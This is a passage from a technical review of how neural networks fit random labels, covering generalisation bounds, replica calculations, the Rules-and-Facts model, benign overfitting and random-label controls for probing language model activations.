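| Perceptron with ±1 weights | Binary labels | 0.83 | Computer-assisted proof (Shmalo, 2026) |
| Wide two-layer ReLU network | Binary labels | 3.8 (2.5 reached) | Replica estimate (training) |
| d × d matrix | One target out of p | 0.72 | Proof |
| GPT-style transformers | Random tokens | 3.5 | Training |
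| Small transformers | Random labels | 0.785 | Training |

These figures differ by a factor of only about five across models ranging from a single matrix to transformers with millions of weights. The number of trained weights is therefore a reasonable first guide to how many random labels a network can fit, but it can mislead when weights are redundant. For example, replacing the d × d matrix with a product of two such matrices doubles the number of weights without letting the model express anything new, so the capacity per weight is halved.

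Frozen weights also complicate the count. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), the language model GPT-2 memorised random orderings of bytes even though training could adjust only 1,000 numbers, each of which moved its weights along a fixed random direction. A model starting from random weights could not do this efficiently, so the frozen weights from earlier training must have helped, although they stored nothing about the new data.

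## From fitting random labels to bounds on generalisation

If the best classifier in a class can barely beat chance on random labels, no classifier in that class can have a test error far above its training error, whatever rule sets the labels. The Rademacher complexity R, which equals 1 minus twice the lowest error on random labels, links performance on random labels to the gap between test and training error. Theorists can only put an upper limit on R for most classes, but physicists were in effect already calculating it for the perceptron with Gaussian inputs in the late 1980s.

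### A guarantee for every labelling rule

In the form that Abbara and colleagues use, the uniform convergence bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every classifier h in the class H at once:

test error of h ≤ training error of h + R(H) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

Here R is an average over inputs as well as labels. The last term is small: with 50,000 examples and δ = 1%, it adds one percentage point. The proof compares the training set with an imaginary second one, which *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a ghost sample:

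1. Draw n further examples. A classifier's error on them equals its test error on average, so the largest gap between test and training error in the class is, on average, no bigger than the largest gap between ghost and training error.
2. Pair each ghost example with a training example and toss a coin to decide whether to swap them. Both come from the same distribution, so swapping changes nothing on average, but it multiplies the pair's contribution to the gap by a random sign σᵢ.
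3. The ghost half and the training half now each measure how well a classifier's errors can match random signs. The error on an example is (1 − yᵢh(xᵢ))/2, so each half contributes at most half the largest possible average of σᵢyᵢh(xᵢ).
4. Whatever yᵢ is, σᵢyᵢ is a fair coin toss. Each half therefore contributes R/2, and together they contribute R.

The true labels disappear in step 4. The guarantee therefore holds for every rule, but it can't benefit from any rule being simple.

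Random labels are nearly the worst case for such a guarantee. The classifier that fits them best has a training error of ½(1 − R) and a test error of ½, so its gap is R/2. Any bound that ignores the labels has to cover this case and can't be lower than R/2, so the theorem's bound is at most twice as large as it needs to be. The factor of two can't be dropped in general, because a class that can realise every labelling contains a classifier that is right on the training set and wrong everywhere else. Its gap is 1, twice the gap for random labels.

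### The fewest errors as a ground-state energy

In the physicists' version of the problem, each setting of the weights is a state of a physical system, and its energy is the number of training labels it gets wrong. The random inputs and labels act like impurities frozen into a material. At temperature T, a state with E errors has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), so raising the temperature gives more weight to states with more errors. As T falls to zero, only the states with the fewest errors, called the ground states, remain.

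The ground-state energy per example is therefore the lowest error on random labels, ½(1 − R). Abbara and colleagues pointed out this identity in 2019. It converts older results about the energy of a perceptron into values of R, for which learning theory normally gives only an upper bound such as C√(v/n), where v is the VC dimension and C is a constant.

A computer search is a poor substitute for the calculation because minimising the number of errors beyond capacity is NP-complete, as Györgyi notes in *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem of the McCulloch-Pitts neuron*. No known algorithm solves large cases efficiently in general. In *Beyond storage capacity in a single model neuron*, Györgyi and Reimann compared theory with simulation, using as many examples as weights and a required margin of 1. They calculated that the lowest possible share of failures was 13.6%.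 An earlier simulation had reached 21%, and theirs reached 15% after running for about a day on 28 computers.

### The perceptron's curve

Below α = 2, a perceptron can fit all the random labels, so R = 1 and the bound is useless. Above α = 2, R decreases, and for large α it is proportional to 1/√α. Abbara and colleagues prove this rate with upper and lower limits on R. The upper limit is C√(p/n) = C/√α, because the VC dimension of the perceptron is p. For the lower limit, they use the weights Σ yᵢxᵢ, which misclassify a fraction Q(1/√α) of the examples, so R is at least 1 − 2Q(1/√α), or about 0.80/√α for large α.

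Any trained classifier gives a lower limit on R in the same way. At α = 10, least squares gets 37% of random labels wrong on a Gaussian cloud, so R is at least 0.26. The hinge loss gets 36% wrong, which raises the limit to about 0.28.

Cover's count gives an upper limit on R with no unknown constant. For large n and α above 2, a perceptron can produce about 2^(nH(1/α)) labelings, where H(e) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The probability that a given labeling differs from a random one on at most a fraction e of the points is about 2^(−n(1−H(e))). If H(e) is less than 1 − H(1/α), there are too few labelings for any of them to come that close. At α = 10, the best perceptron must therefore get at least 12% of the labels wrong, so R is at most 0.76.

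This upper limit applies to any inputs in general position, including photographs. The exact curve has been calculated only for idealised inputs, and applying it to real images depends on Gerace and colleagues' conjecture that universality extends to non-convex losses.

### Why the simplest replica calculation fails

The simplest replica calculation assumes that all the best weight vectors are equally similar to one another. It predicts that R falls as α^(−1/3), which is too slow. The wrong exponent comes from how the calculation treats a single example.

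Scale the weights so that the score of a new example has variance 1. When the aim is to reduce the number of errors, moving a score helps only if it crosses zero. The calculation therefore moves a score exactly to zero if it starts on the wrong side within some distance x, and leaves it alone if it starts further away. The weights allow only a limited amount of movement, because the mean squared change in the scores must equal 1/α. This fixes x:

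∫₀ˣ t² φ(t) dt = 1/α

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. For large α, x is small and the density is almost flat between 0 and x, so the left-hand side is proportional to x³. Then x is proportional to α^(−1/3), and so is the share of examples that training rescues. The result is R ≈ 1.56/α^(1/3).

This can't be right, because at α = 1,000 the formula for x implies that the best perceptron gets 42.2% of the labels wrong, but by Cover's count it must get at least 43.7% wrong.

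The simple calculation wrongly assumes that a small change in the weights has only small effects. Examples just beyond the distance x are almost worth correcting, and in this calculation there are many of them, because the density of scores jumps at that distance. A slight change in the weights makes some of them worth correcting, which changes the weights again and affects others. The best perceptrons therefore fall into many separate groups that misclassify different examples. The calculation treats these groups as one, so it predicts too few errors.

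The next simplest version, one-step replica symmetry breaking, allows for groups of similar solutions. Abbara and colleagues found that it gives the correct power, α^(−1/2), and that adding groups within groups makes no visible difference to the curve. In *Parisi Phase in a Neuron*, Györgyi and Reimann report that the two-step version is still unstable, and that earlier work implies the same for any finite number of levels. They propose an unlimited hierarchy of groups as the exact solution. Learning theory supplied the rate that the physicists' calculation had to reproduce. Abbara and colleagues left open whether replica theory can also give the exact constant in front of 1/√α.

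### When the labels follow a rule

To see how pessimistic the bound is, Abbara and colleagues compared it with a teacher–student task. One perceptron, the teacher, has random weights and labels Gaussian inputs. Another, the student, trains on these labels. A perfect fit always exists, so the training error is zero and the bound on the test error is R itself. The test error here is that of a typical student, drawn at random from all those that fit every label. Solving the standard equations for this task gives the last column:

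| α | R is at least (least squares) | R is at most (counting) | Test error of a typical student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (exact) | 1 (exact) | 24% |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.6% |

For large α the student's error is about 0.62/α, while the bound is proportional to 1/√α. With a hundred times as many examples, the error falls to a hundredth and the bound only to a tenth. (Abbara and colleagues define the student's error as 1 minus the average product of the two perceptrons' answers, which is twice the share of wrong answers, so the real difference is larger than in their plots.)

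They attribute the difference to the worst-case nature of the bound, which must hold for every possible teacher. That is only part of the reason, because another classical argument also holds for every teacher and gives the faster rate. It can be applied to perceptrons whose weights are all ±1, of which there are 2ᵖ. A perceptron with test error ε fits all n examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε). The expected number of perceptrons that have test error of at least ε and still fit every example is therefore at most 2ᵖe^(−nε). This goes to zero as p grows if ε exceeds (ln 2)/α, which is 6.9% at α = 10. At the same α, the Rademacher complexity of this class is still at least 0.2.

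The faster argument uses the fact that the training error is zero. A bound based on Rademacher complexity has to hold for all classifiers at once, including those that are wrong half the time, whose training errors vary most by chance. Much of the difference in rate comes from this bound ignoring the training error, rather than from the labels being random.

### A bound of 1 and a network that generalises

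The perceptron is too simple to reproduce the 2017 finding that networks able to fit random labels also generalised. The typical student still misclassifies 24% of new examples at α = 2, where the perceptron's bound becomes informative. Abbara and colleagues therefore turned to the committee machine, which takes the majority vote of K perceptrons.

The capacity of a committee machine with K hidden units is of order K√(log K) examples per input dimension, so R stays at 1 up to that point. If another committee machine supplies the labels, the error of a typical student is of order K/α once α, the number of examples per input dimension, is much larger than K. For large K, α can be much larger than K and still be below capacity. In that range the student generalises, but the bound does not rule out any error rate.

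This range widens very slowly, because √(log K) is only about 3 for 10,000 hidden units and about 3.7 for a million. At the upper end of the range, the student's error is of order 1/√(log K), so it is very small only for enormous networks. The difference between the bound and the error is easier to see beyond the capacity, where the bound is of order √(K√(log K)/α). With 10,000 hidden units and α = 100K, and ignoring constants, the bound is about 0.17 and the error about 0.01. Abbara and colleagues inferred this form of the bound from the capacity but did not prove it. This error is for a typical student among all those that fit, and an efficient training algorithm might not find one as good.

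### Measures that depend on the labels

The committee machine has a complexity of 1 and can still learn a particular rule well, so the 2017 experiments no longer look paradoxical. It doesn't explain why networks generalise on photographs, because its rule was set by a teacher network of the same kind as the student, and nobody knows whether the labels of photographs come from such a rule.

The usual reply is that a bound for real data must use a quantity that depends on the labels, and the simplest candidate is the length of the trained weights. For linear scores θ·x with weights of length Γ and inputs with variance 1 in every direction, Abbara and colleagues calculate that the complexity is exactly Γ/√α. If such weights give every training example a score with the correct sign and magnitude at least 1, then by a standard argument the test error is at most 2Γ/√α plus a small term.

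Suppose one coordinate is +5 for one class and −5 for the other, and the remaining coordinates are Gaussian noise. Weights of length 0.2 are enough to fit the true labels, and at α = 1 the bound is about 0.4. Fitting random labels on the same inputs takes weights about ten times as long, so the bound is above 4 and guarantees nothing, as it should. The complexity of the perceptron's signs is 1 for both the true and the random labels.

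A bound based on the length of the weights can stay uninformative even when the error falls as 1/α. This happens when a perceptron labels a single Gaussian cloud, because some points lie very close to the perceptron's boundary and the student needs longer and longer weights as α grows.

For deep networks, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) combines weight size and sharpness, the rise in training loss when the weights change slightly, into a measure of generalisation. Networks trained on random CIFAR-10 labels needed larger weights than those trained on true labels to reach the same expected sharpness of 0.05. A measure of generalisation should be worse for random labels, as it is here, but this doesn't establish that the measure explains the test error.

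Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) write in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that whether uniform convergence can account for practical networks at all "remains unclear after much investigation". They also stress that a learner needs a small training error as well as a small generalisation gap. In their example, a function on the numbers 0 to 18 takes the values 4, 8 and 11 at 4, 8 and 11. The rule f(x) = x fits, and so does a cubic in arithmetic modulo 19 that gives f(0) = 9. Each belongs to a class of only 361 functions, so a bound based on class size is the same for both. The three observations can't justify preferring the first class without an assumption about which rules are likely.

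## Training sets that mix a rule with random labels

Many training sets contain both a pattern and exceptions to it. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but "go" becomes "went", and no rule gives the capital of France. Farné and colleagues built a solvable version of this situation, the Rules-and-Facts model, in which some labels follow a rule, the rest are random, and a classifier has to get both kinds right. Zdeborová got the idea from a conversation with ChatGPT in March 2025. She asked it for existing examples, and it cited a paper that doesn't exist and later proposed the model.

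### The model and its two errors

The inputs are drawn from a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1 in every direction. A teacher perceptron with random weights supplies the rule. With probability ε, an example is a fact and gets a label chosen by coin toss. Otherwise it gets the teacher's label. The learner is trained on n examples, and nothing in them marks which are facts. Here α means n/d, because some of the classifiers below use many more than d coordinates.

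Since half the facts agree with the rule by chance, a data set in which someone had flipped each of the teacher's labels with probability ε/2 would look exactly the same. The training data are therefore ordinary label noise, and the model differs only in how it scores the result:

- The generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which the classifier disagrees with the teacher.
- The memorisation error is the share of the facts in the training set that the classifier gets wrong.

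A classifier that recovered the teacher exactly would have a generalisation error of zero and a memorisation error of 50%. This would be a perfect result in the usual study of noisy labels, but here the classifier is also meant to memorise the random labels, which it would fail to do.

### The trade-off in a linear classifier

A perceptron uses the same weights to learn the rule and to memorise the random labels. If these weights make an angle of φ degrees with the teacher's weights, the generalisation error is φ/180, because the perceptron and the teacher disagree only on inputs that fall between their boundaries. Turning the weights away from the teacher's to fit a random label therefore reduces accuracy on new inputs.

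The ridge penalty λ controls how far the weights turn. Farné and colleagues work through the case ε = 0.1 with two rule-following examples per dimension, so α ≈ 2.22. For least squares, their formulas give a memorisation error of 19.6% and a generalisation error of 22.9% as λ goes to zero. Raising λ to about 0.42 lowers the generalisation error to its minimum of 20.8% but raises the memorisation error to 24.4%. With an infinite penalty, both errors are higher than in the other two cases, at 32.4% for memorisation and 23.9% for generalisation.

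With fewer examples, the perceptron can memorise every fact, but it may fail to learn any of the rule. At α = 1, unpenalised least squares fits all the labels and has a generalisation error of 50%. This is the same peak at n = p, but it now affects the classification error too, because there is a rule to learn. The best penalty would reduce the generalisation error at α = 1 to 28%.

### How far a rule extends the hinge threshold

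Unpenalised least squares stops memorising perfectly at α = 1 for any ε, as long as the training set includes some facts. For the hinge loss, the threshold depends on ε, because a rule makes the labels easier to separate. Gardner's capacity formula can be adapted to calculate the size of this effect.

Let u be an example's score under the teacher, and suppose the perceptron puts t units of weight on the teacher's direction for every unit on the others. The teacher's direction then contributes t·y·u towards the correct side. If the label y agrees with the rule, this is a head start, and the remaining weights can fall short by that amount. If y contradicts the rule, they have to make up a deficit. The perceptron can choose t, so

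1/α_c = minimum over t of E[max(0, g − t·y·u)²]

where g is a standard Gaussian variable. Working out the minimum gives the equation that Farné and colleagues derived by another route:

1 = α_c [½ − ((1 − ε)/π) arctan(α_c(1 − ε)/π)]

| Share of random labels, ε | Threshold α_c | Random labels fitted per dimension, εα_c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.99 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 3.81 | 0.38 |
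| 0.01 | 8.5 | 0.09 |

As ε goes to zero, the threshold grows without limit, roughly as (6.6/ε)^(1/3), so making the facts ten times rarer only about doubles it. The last column falls because the examples that follow the rule also use up capacity. With 1,000 dimensions, a perceptron can fit 2,000 labels if all are random and about 3,810 if a tenth are random, but only 381 of those 3,810 are facts.

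Requiring a linear classifier to recall every fact makes it generalise worse. At α = 3.81 and ε = 0.1, the perceptron that gets every training label right has a generalisation error of 23.6%. Least squares with the best penalty has a generalisation error of 16.1% on the same data, but it gets 34% of the facts wrong.

### How a kernel divides the work

A nonlinear kernel can avoid most of this trade-off. The kernels in the model depend only on ρ = x·x′/d, the inner product of two inputs divided by the dimension. In high dimensions, two different inputs are nearly at right angles, so ρ is close to 0, while for an input paired with itself ρ is close to 1. Only two features of the kernel then matter:

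μ₁² = K′(0)  and  μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The first is the slope of the kernel near zero, where it is practically a straight line. The second is how far the kernel at ρ = 1 exceeds that line. (The constant K(0) has no effect on the errors.)

For the square loss, we can follow the division of labour through the training equation:

1. Kernel regression gives each training example a coefficient cᵢ by solving (K + αλI)c = y, where K is now the table of kernel values. (Farné and colleagues add up the loss instead of averaging it, so their λ is αλ here.)
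2. Apart from the constant, K is close to μ₁² times the table of linear inner products, plus μ⋆² on the diagonal. The coefficients are therefore those of linear ridge regression with a penalty of μ⋆² + αλ.
3. On a new input, only the linear part contributes to the score. For the rule, then, the nonlinear remainder does nothing except add to the penalty.
4. On training example j, the remainder adds μ⋆²cⱼ. This is a fraction μ⋆²/(μ⋆² + αλ) of the gap between the label and the linear part's score.

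As λ goes to zero, that fraction approaches 1, and the kernel fits every label exactly at any α. The linear part learns the rule by ridge regression, and the remainder works like a look-up table that corrects the linear part's mistakes on the training set.

The best total penalty for the rule is the ratio of noise to signal in the labels as a linear classifier sees them. Relative to μ₁², this is

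ν = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

which is 0.94 at ε = 0.1. Even without any random labels it is 0.57, because the sign of the teacher's score isn't a linear function of the input, and the part that a linear fit misses acts as noise. If μ⋆²/μ₁² is less than ν, the kernel needs some explicit penalty to learn the rule as well as possible. If it equals ν, the kernel already has the right amount built in. These are the errors for the square loss at ε = 0.1 and α ≈ 2.22, calculated from the formulas of Farné and colleagues:

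| Classifier | μ⋆²/μ₁² | Generalisation error, λ → 0 | Memorisation error, λ → 0 | Generalisation error, best λ | Memorisation error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 22.9% | 19.6% | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| Error-function kernel | 0.09 | 22.1% | 0% | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| ReLU kernel | 0.36 | 21.2% | 0% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Kernel with the ideal ratio | 0.94 | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

Once λ is tuned, the first three learn the rule equally well, as measured by generalisation error, but they differ greatly in how many facts they memorise.

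A kernel can also be too nonlinear. With a ratio of 4, the built-in penalty is too strong, and the generalisation error is 21.7% even without an explicit penalty. Memorising adds no further error in that case, but the kernel was a poor choice for the rule. The ideal ratio depends on ε and not on α, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change which kernel is best.

These results are for the limit of infinitely many random features. Farné and colleagues find that the errors with finitely many features quickly approach those of the kernel as the number of features grows, but perfect recall requires enough features.

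### The hinge loss and the best possible error

The lowest generalisation error that any method could achieve in this example is 0.2008, the error of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the true data-generating process and averages over every teacher consistent with the data. The lowest error with the square loss is 0.2084. With a tuned penalty, the hinge loss reaches 0.2094 for the linear classifier, 0.2068 for the error-function kernel and 0.2031 for the ReLU kernel, so the choice of kernel here affects how well the rule is learned as well as how well the facts are memorised. With the hinge loss, no kernel exactly achieves both the lowest generalisation error and the lowest memorisation error, because the lowest generalisation error always requires a positive penalty and leaves some facts unmemorised.

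These differences are small, but they grow with more data. For large α, the generalisation error of the square loss falls as 1/√α for every kernel and every fixed penalty, while the Bayes-optimal error falls as 1/α. At ε = 0.1 and α = 100, the square loss has an error of about 3.1%, compared with a Bayes-optimal error of about 0.7%. In numerical solutions, the error of the hinge loss also appears to fall as 1/√α.

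Farné and colleagues ask whether any neural network can learn the rule at the faster rate and still recall the facts. A program could easily do both by adding a look-up table of the training set to the Bayes-optimal classifier, since a new Gaussian input never coincides with an old one. It is not yet known whether ordinary training can produce something equivalent.

### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

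Farné and colleagues ran a test on photographs from three CIFAR-10 classes. Cats had the label +1 and dogs −1, which supplied the rule, and each automobile had a random label. With a fixed Gaussian kernel, the trade-off looked much as in the theory. The kernel width that gave the best test accuracy with a tuned penalty differed from the best width with almost no penalty. The agreement was only qualitative, because two kernels with the same μ₁ and μ⋆ had different errors on the photographs, where the theory predicted identical ones.

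They then trained convolutional networks on 6,144 images, of which 1,228 were automobiles. After training without a penalty, they froze each network's features and refitted only the last layer, with penalties from zero to infinity. With random, untrained features, the last layer could again fit all the facts, but the version with the best test accuracy got many of them wrong. Training the features of a two-layer network reduced both the test error and the error on the facts, but did not remove the conflict between them. In a four-layer network with about the same number of weights, the version with the best test accuracy still classified every automobile correctly.

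This is good evidence that trained features can ease the trade-off, but the design made the task easier in two ways. First, the features had already learned to fit the random labels before any penalty applied, so penalising the last layer could not remove the facts from the features. A stricter version, which penalised all the weights throughout training, showed the same tendency, although several runs reached the time limit before converging. Second, the facts were all cars. A network that can tell cars from pets can fit the facts separately from the rule, whereas in the Gaussian model the inputs for both come from the same distribution. Mixing randomly labelled cats and dogs with correctly labelled ones would be a harder test.

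### Benign overfitting

The kernel that fits every wrong label and still learns the rule is a case of benign overfitting. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) uses this term for methods that fit noisy training data exactly but approach the best possible test error as the training set grows. Overfitting is tempered if the test error settles at a higher level, and catastrophic if the classifier ends up useless.

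The nearest-neighbour rule is a simple tempered case. It gives a new input the label of the closest training example, so it recalls every fact. With few dimensions and plenty of data, the closest example almost always lies on the same side of the teacher's boundary as the new input, but that example's label is wrong with probability ε/2. With ε = 0.1, the generalisation error therefore stays at about 5% however much data there is. The linear classifier at α = 1 has an error of 50% and behaves like the catastrophic case.

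By this definition, all the nonlinear kernels in the Rules-and-Facts model overfit benignly, because their generalisation error goes to zero for large α even with no penalty. On a given training set, however, fitting the noise can still raise the error. Perfect recall raises the error-function kernel's generalisation error by 1.3 percentage points at α ≈ 2.22, and only kernels with a ratio of at least ν avoid any increase. When a paper reports benign overfitting, it is worth checking whether it means the error at large α or the effect of fitting the noise on a given training set.

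Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, separates the noise a model stores from the noise that reaches its predictions on new inputs. All classifiers that exactly fit the same noisy labels store the same amount of label noise, so this amount can't explain why some of them generalise and others don't. In the Rules-and-Facts model at ε = 0.1, it would be 0.29 bits per example, the entropy of a coin that lands heads 5% of the time.

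His main example has 4,096 training points, one informative feature, 16 irrelevant ones and labels that are wrong 15% of the time on average. Five methods all had a training error of 0.1%, but their test errors exceeded the best possible by 13.1 percentage points for a full-depth decision tree, 12.5 for the nearest-neighbour rule, 6.4 for gradient boosting, 0.5 for a random forest and 0.1 for a method built for the purpose. This method looks up the stored label if the input is in the training set, and otherwise takes a majority vote among training points with the same value of the informative feature. The remainder of a nonlinear kernel has nearly the same effect as this look-up table.

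In high dimensions, a model can memorise random labels and still predict well only because new inputs are far from the training inputs. In a low-dimensional space with many examples, memorising a wrong label also changes the predictions for nearby inputs, as in the nearest-neighbour rule. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that nearly all the results on benign overfitting in neural networks need many more dimensions than examples, and studies data of fixed dimension instead. Some results also make strong assumptions about the classes. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) proved that two-layer networks can fit labels that an adversary has partly corrupted and still reach the best achievable test error, but it assumed two well-separated classes.

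Photographs seem to fall outside these favourable conditions. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports that overfitting a ResNet stopped being benign when random labels were added to CIFAR-10. Widening the network was enough to reduce the damage. This fits the simulations of Advani and Saxe, in which long training harmed nonlinear networks most when their size matched the number of examples.

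If the random labels are mistakes, one can also try to keep the network from storing them. In *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020) changed 80% of the MNIST training labels to wrong digits. They proved that a network whose weights hold no information about this noise must get at least 80% of the training labels wrong, and that one bit per example lowers the minimum to 40.5%. Their method limits this information by training the network on gradients that a second network predicts without seeing the labels. The resulting classifier stayed at about 20% training accuracy and did well on correctly labelled digits, while networks with dropout or weight decay memorised wrong labels and did poorly. As scored in the Rules-and-Facts model, the same classifier would fail at recall, because its training was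 designed to keep it from storing the labels used to measure memorisation error.

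## Random labels as a control for probes

Researchers train probes on a network's internal activations to find out what those activations encode. For example, to look for a representation of truth in a language model, they can feed it true and false statements, record the activations of one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two kinds apart, keeping the language model frozen. If the probe scores well, the layer may encode truth, or the probe may have memorised its examples. The score doesn't show that the model *uses* the information in either case. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that showing this requires an intervention on the activations.

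Concern about memorisation is nearly as old as probes. Ketha and Ramaswamy quote Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who brought linear probes into computer vision, as saying they wanted to avoid settings where models can fit random labels, because probe measurements there would be "entirely meaningless".

### Why training accuracy is no evidence

Many language models with about eight billion weights have 4,096 coordinates per layer. A linear classifier on p coordinates can typically fit random labels on up to n = 2p examples, so a linear probe on such a layer can fit almost any labelling of about 8,000 examples in general position. With 1,000 examples, it can reach 100% training accuracy on every possible labelling if the activations are linearly independent.

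Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, measured how often this happens with real labels. They trained a linear classifier on each of 28 layers for six datasets of human-written text, and it reached zero training error on 152 of the 168 training sets (90%). Some fits did not converge, so they call the count a diagnostic and not a certificate. Those failures can only have lowered the count, because a classifier with no errors proves that the data are separable.

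Probes trained on separable data could still be inaccurate on held-out data. On a hate-speech dataset, 26 of the 28 training sets were separable, yet average held-out accuracy was only 71% to 77% across six language models, even with a ridge penalty tuned on validation data. Over all the datasets, average accuracy was 3.5 points lower with a small fixed penalty than with the tuned one.

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of training examples, n, and found that held-out accuracy largely followed a prediction based on n/p. But they kept p fixed within each comparison, so these results can't show whether accuracy depends on the ratio or on n alone.

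### One random label per word

High accuracy on held-out data shows that a probe has not merely memorised individual training examples, but it may still have memorised labels for words that appear in both the training and test sets. A part-of-speech probe, for example, could learn to map the activations for "dog" to "noun" even if the layer does not represent nouns as a category.

Hewitt and Liang designed their control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. The task gives each word one random part-of-speech tag, with the tags drawn to be about as frequent as in real text. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

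Suppose the training text contains "dog" three times. With one random label per word, a probe that can identify the word gets every later "dog" right. If we instead toss a coin for each occurrence, the three occurrences might get +1, −1 and +1. The probe may be able to fit all three, because the surrounding words make the activations slightly different, but the next "dog" gets a new toss, so the probe is right half the time. For judging capacity, the control with one label per word has as many independent labels as there are distinct words, however long the text is.

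These are some of the results for ELMo, a language model from 2018, in per cent on held-out text:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty points on the control. Cutting it to ten units barely lowered its part-of-speech accuracy, so most of its capacity was unnecessary for that task. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not help. Suitable weight decay and smaller training sets did, which makes sense if a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary tags.

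The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower there (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that this may explain the probe's small advantage there.

### Objections to the control

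Tiago Pimentel and colleagues criticise the design in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They use a look-up table with no learned parameters and guess the most common label for words not in the table. If 5% of held-out words are new and that guess is wrong 80% of the time, this method is 96% accurate. The best possible "probe" for the control is therefore a pure memoriser. The control also removes ambiguity by giving each word only one tag, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb in English.

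The look-up table is less damaging than it sounds, because it starts from the word, whereas a probe starts from the activations and must first recover the word's identity. How easily it can do so depends on the layer. Success on the control therefore depends partly on the activations, which refutes the stronger claim that only the probe can be responsible for it. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained probes on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. For a small neural network, control accuracy was 69.6% on GPT-2 and 45.7% on the random copy. For a linear probe, it was 48.8% and 35.8%. The probes were the same, so the difference came from the activations.

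Hewitt and Liang found that the linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer, 65.2% on its second, and 75.7% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. Randomising weights can raise or lower control accuracy, presumably depending on whether the word vectors are kept.

Selectivity can rank methods in the wrong order. Li and colleagues tested a third method, which trains a prefix that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag. It had the lowest selectivity of the three, 19.8 points. Judged by accuracy on the random-weight model, however, it learned the least on its own. It scored 13.1% on real parts of speech, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the other two methods reached 39% and 48%.

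Pimentel and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should want a weak probe. If no two sentences give the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A probe can only underestimate that information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. They also ask why memorisation should count against a probe when learning a language involves so much of it.

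They concede that researchers may care about how *easily* a property can be extracted, which seems to be what most people who train probes want to know. Answering that question requires ruling out memorised word identity as the explanation for a probe's accuracy. Their own method does this directly by training one probe on the activations and another on a fixed vector for each word, then comparing the information gained. For parts of speech, the language model BERT beat ordinary word vectors in only five of eleven languages. In English the gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. This comparison avoids arbitrary labels, but it still depends on how well each probe trains, and some of the estimated gains were negative, which the true gain cannot be.

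### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Word-level controls are still in use, but they can give misleading selectivity scores. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed twelve properties through the training of two Pythia language models. For two of them, including the distance between a word and the word it depends on grammatically, selectivity was negative throughout. Word identity was easier to read than the real label, so the negative figure doesn't mean that the property was absent. For properties of word sequences, no sequence in the test set had occurred in training. The control probe therefore did worse than guessing the average, and subtracting its negative score made selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

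Other researchers have used the same name for tests with different labels. For example, *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual test one random answer out of four, cites Hewitt and Liang, and attributes any above-chance control accuracy to the probe's capacity. But each question's label is independent of the others, so a probe of any capacity must score 25% on held-out questions, apart from luck, and selectivity is then accuracy minus chance.

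The same applies to shuffled labels. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models scored 69% to 91% on a three-way task with real labels and 33.2% on average with shuffled ones. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), shuffling labels between sequences left average control accuracy within a quarter of a percentage point of the baseline. A probe with unlimited memory would have produced the same control results.

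Shuffling the labels is still a useful check for data leaks and chance results. Suppose someone probes 32 layers and reports the best accuracy on 200 test examples. With coin-toss labels and independent layers, the best accuracy would be about 57%, not 50%. Running the whole procedure on shuffled labels reveals this, as in a permutation test. Measuring the probe's capacity requires checking how well it fits the shuffled *training* labels.

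A better adaptation bases the random labels on the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will recover an answer when patched into another run. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe might be predicting success from position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The second preserves the success rate at every position, so a probe can outperform it only by distinguishing between activations at the same position.

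Probes can also exploit label frequencies. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, counted a probe as correct if the right word was among its top ten guesses. For the colours of objects, probes on six language models scored 82% to 88%, while the control probes scored 88% to 99%. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could score well by listing the common ones whatever the object was, and the measure could barely detect real knowledge. The results are therefore too weak to support Nadaf's conclusion that the activations contain no recoverable information about which object has which colour.

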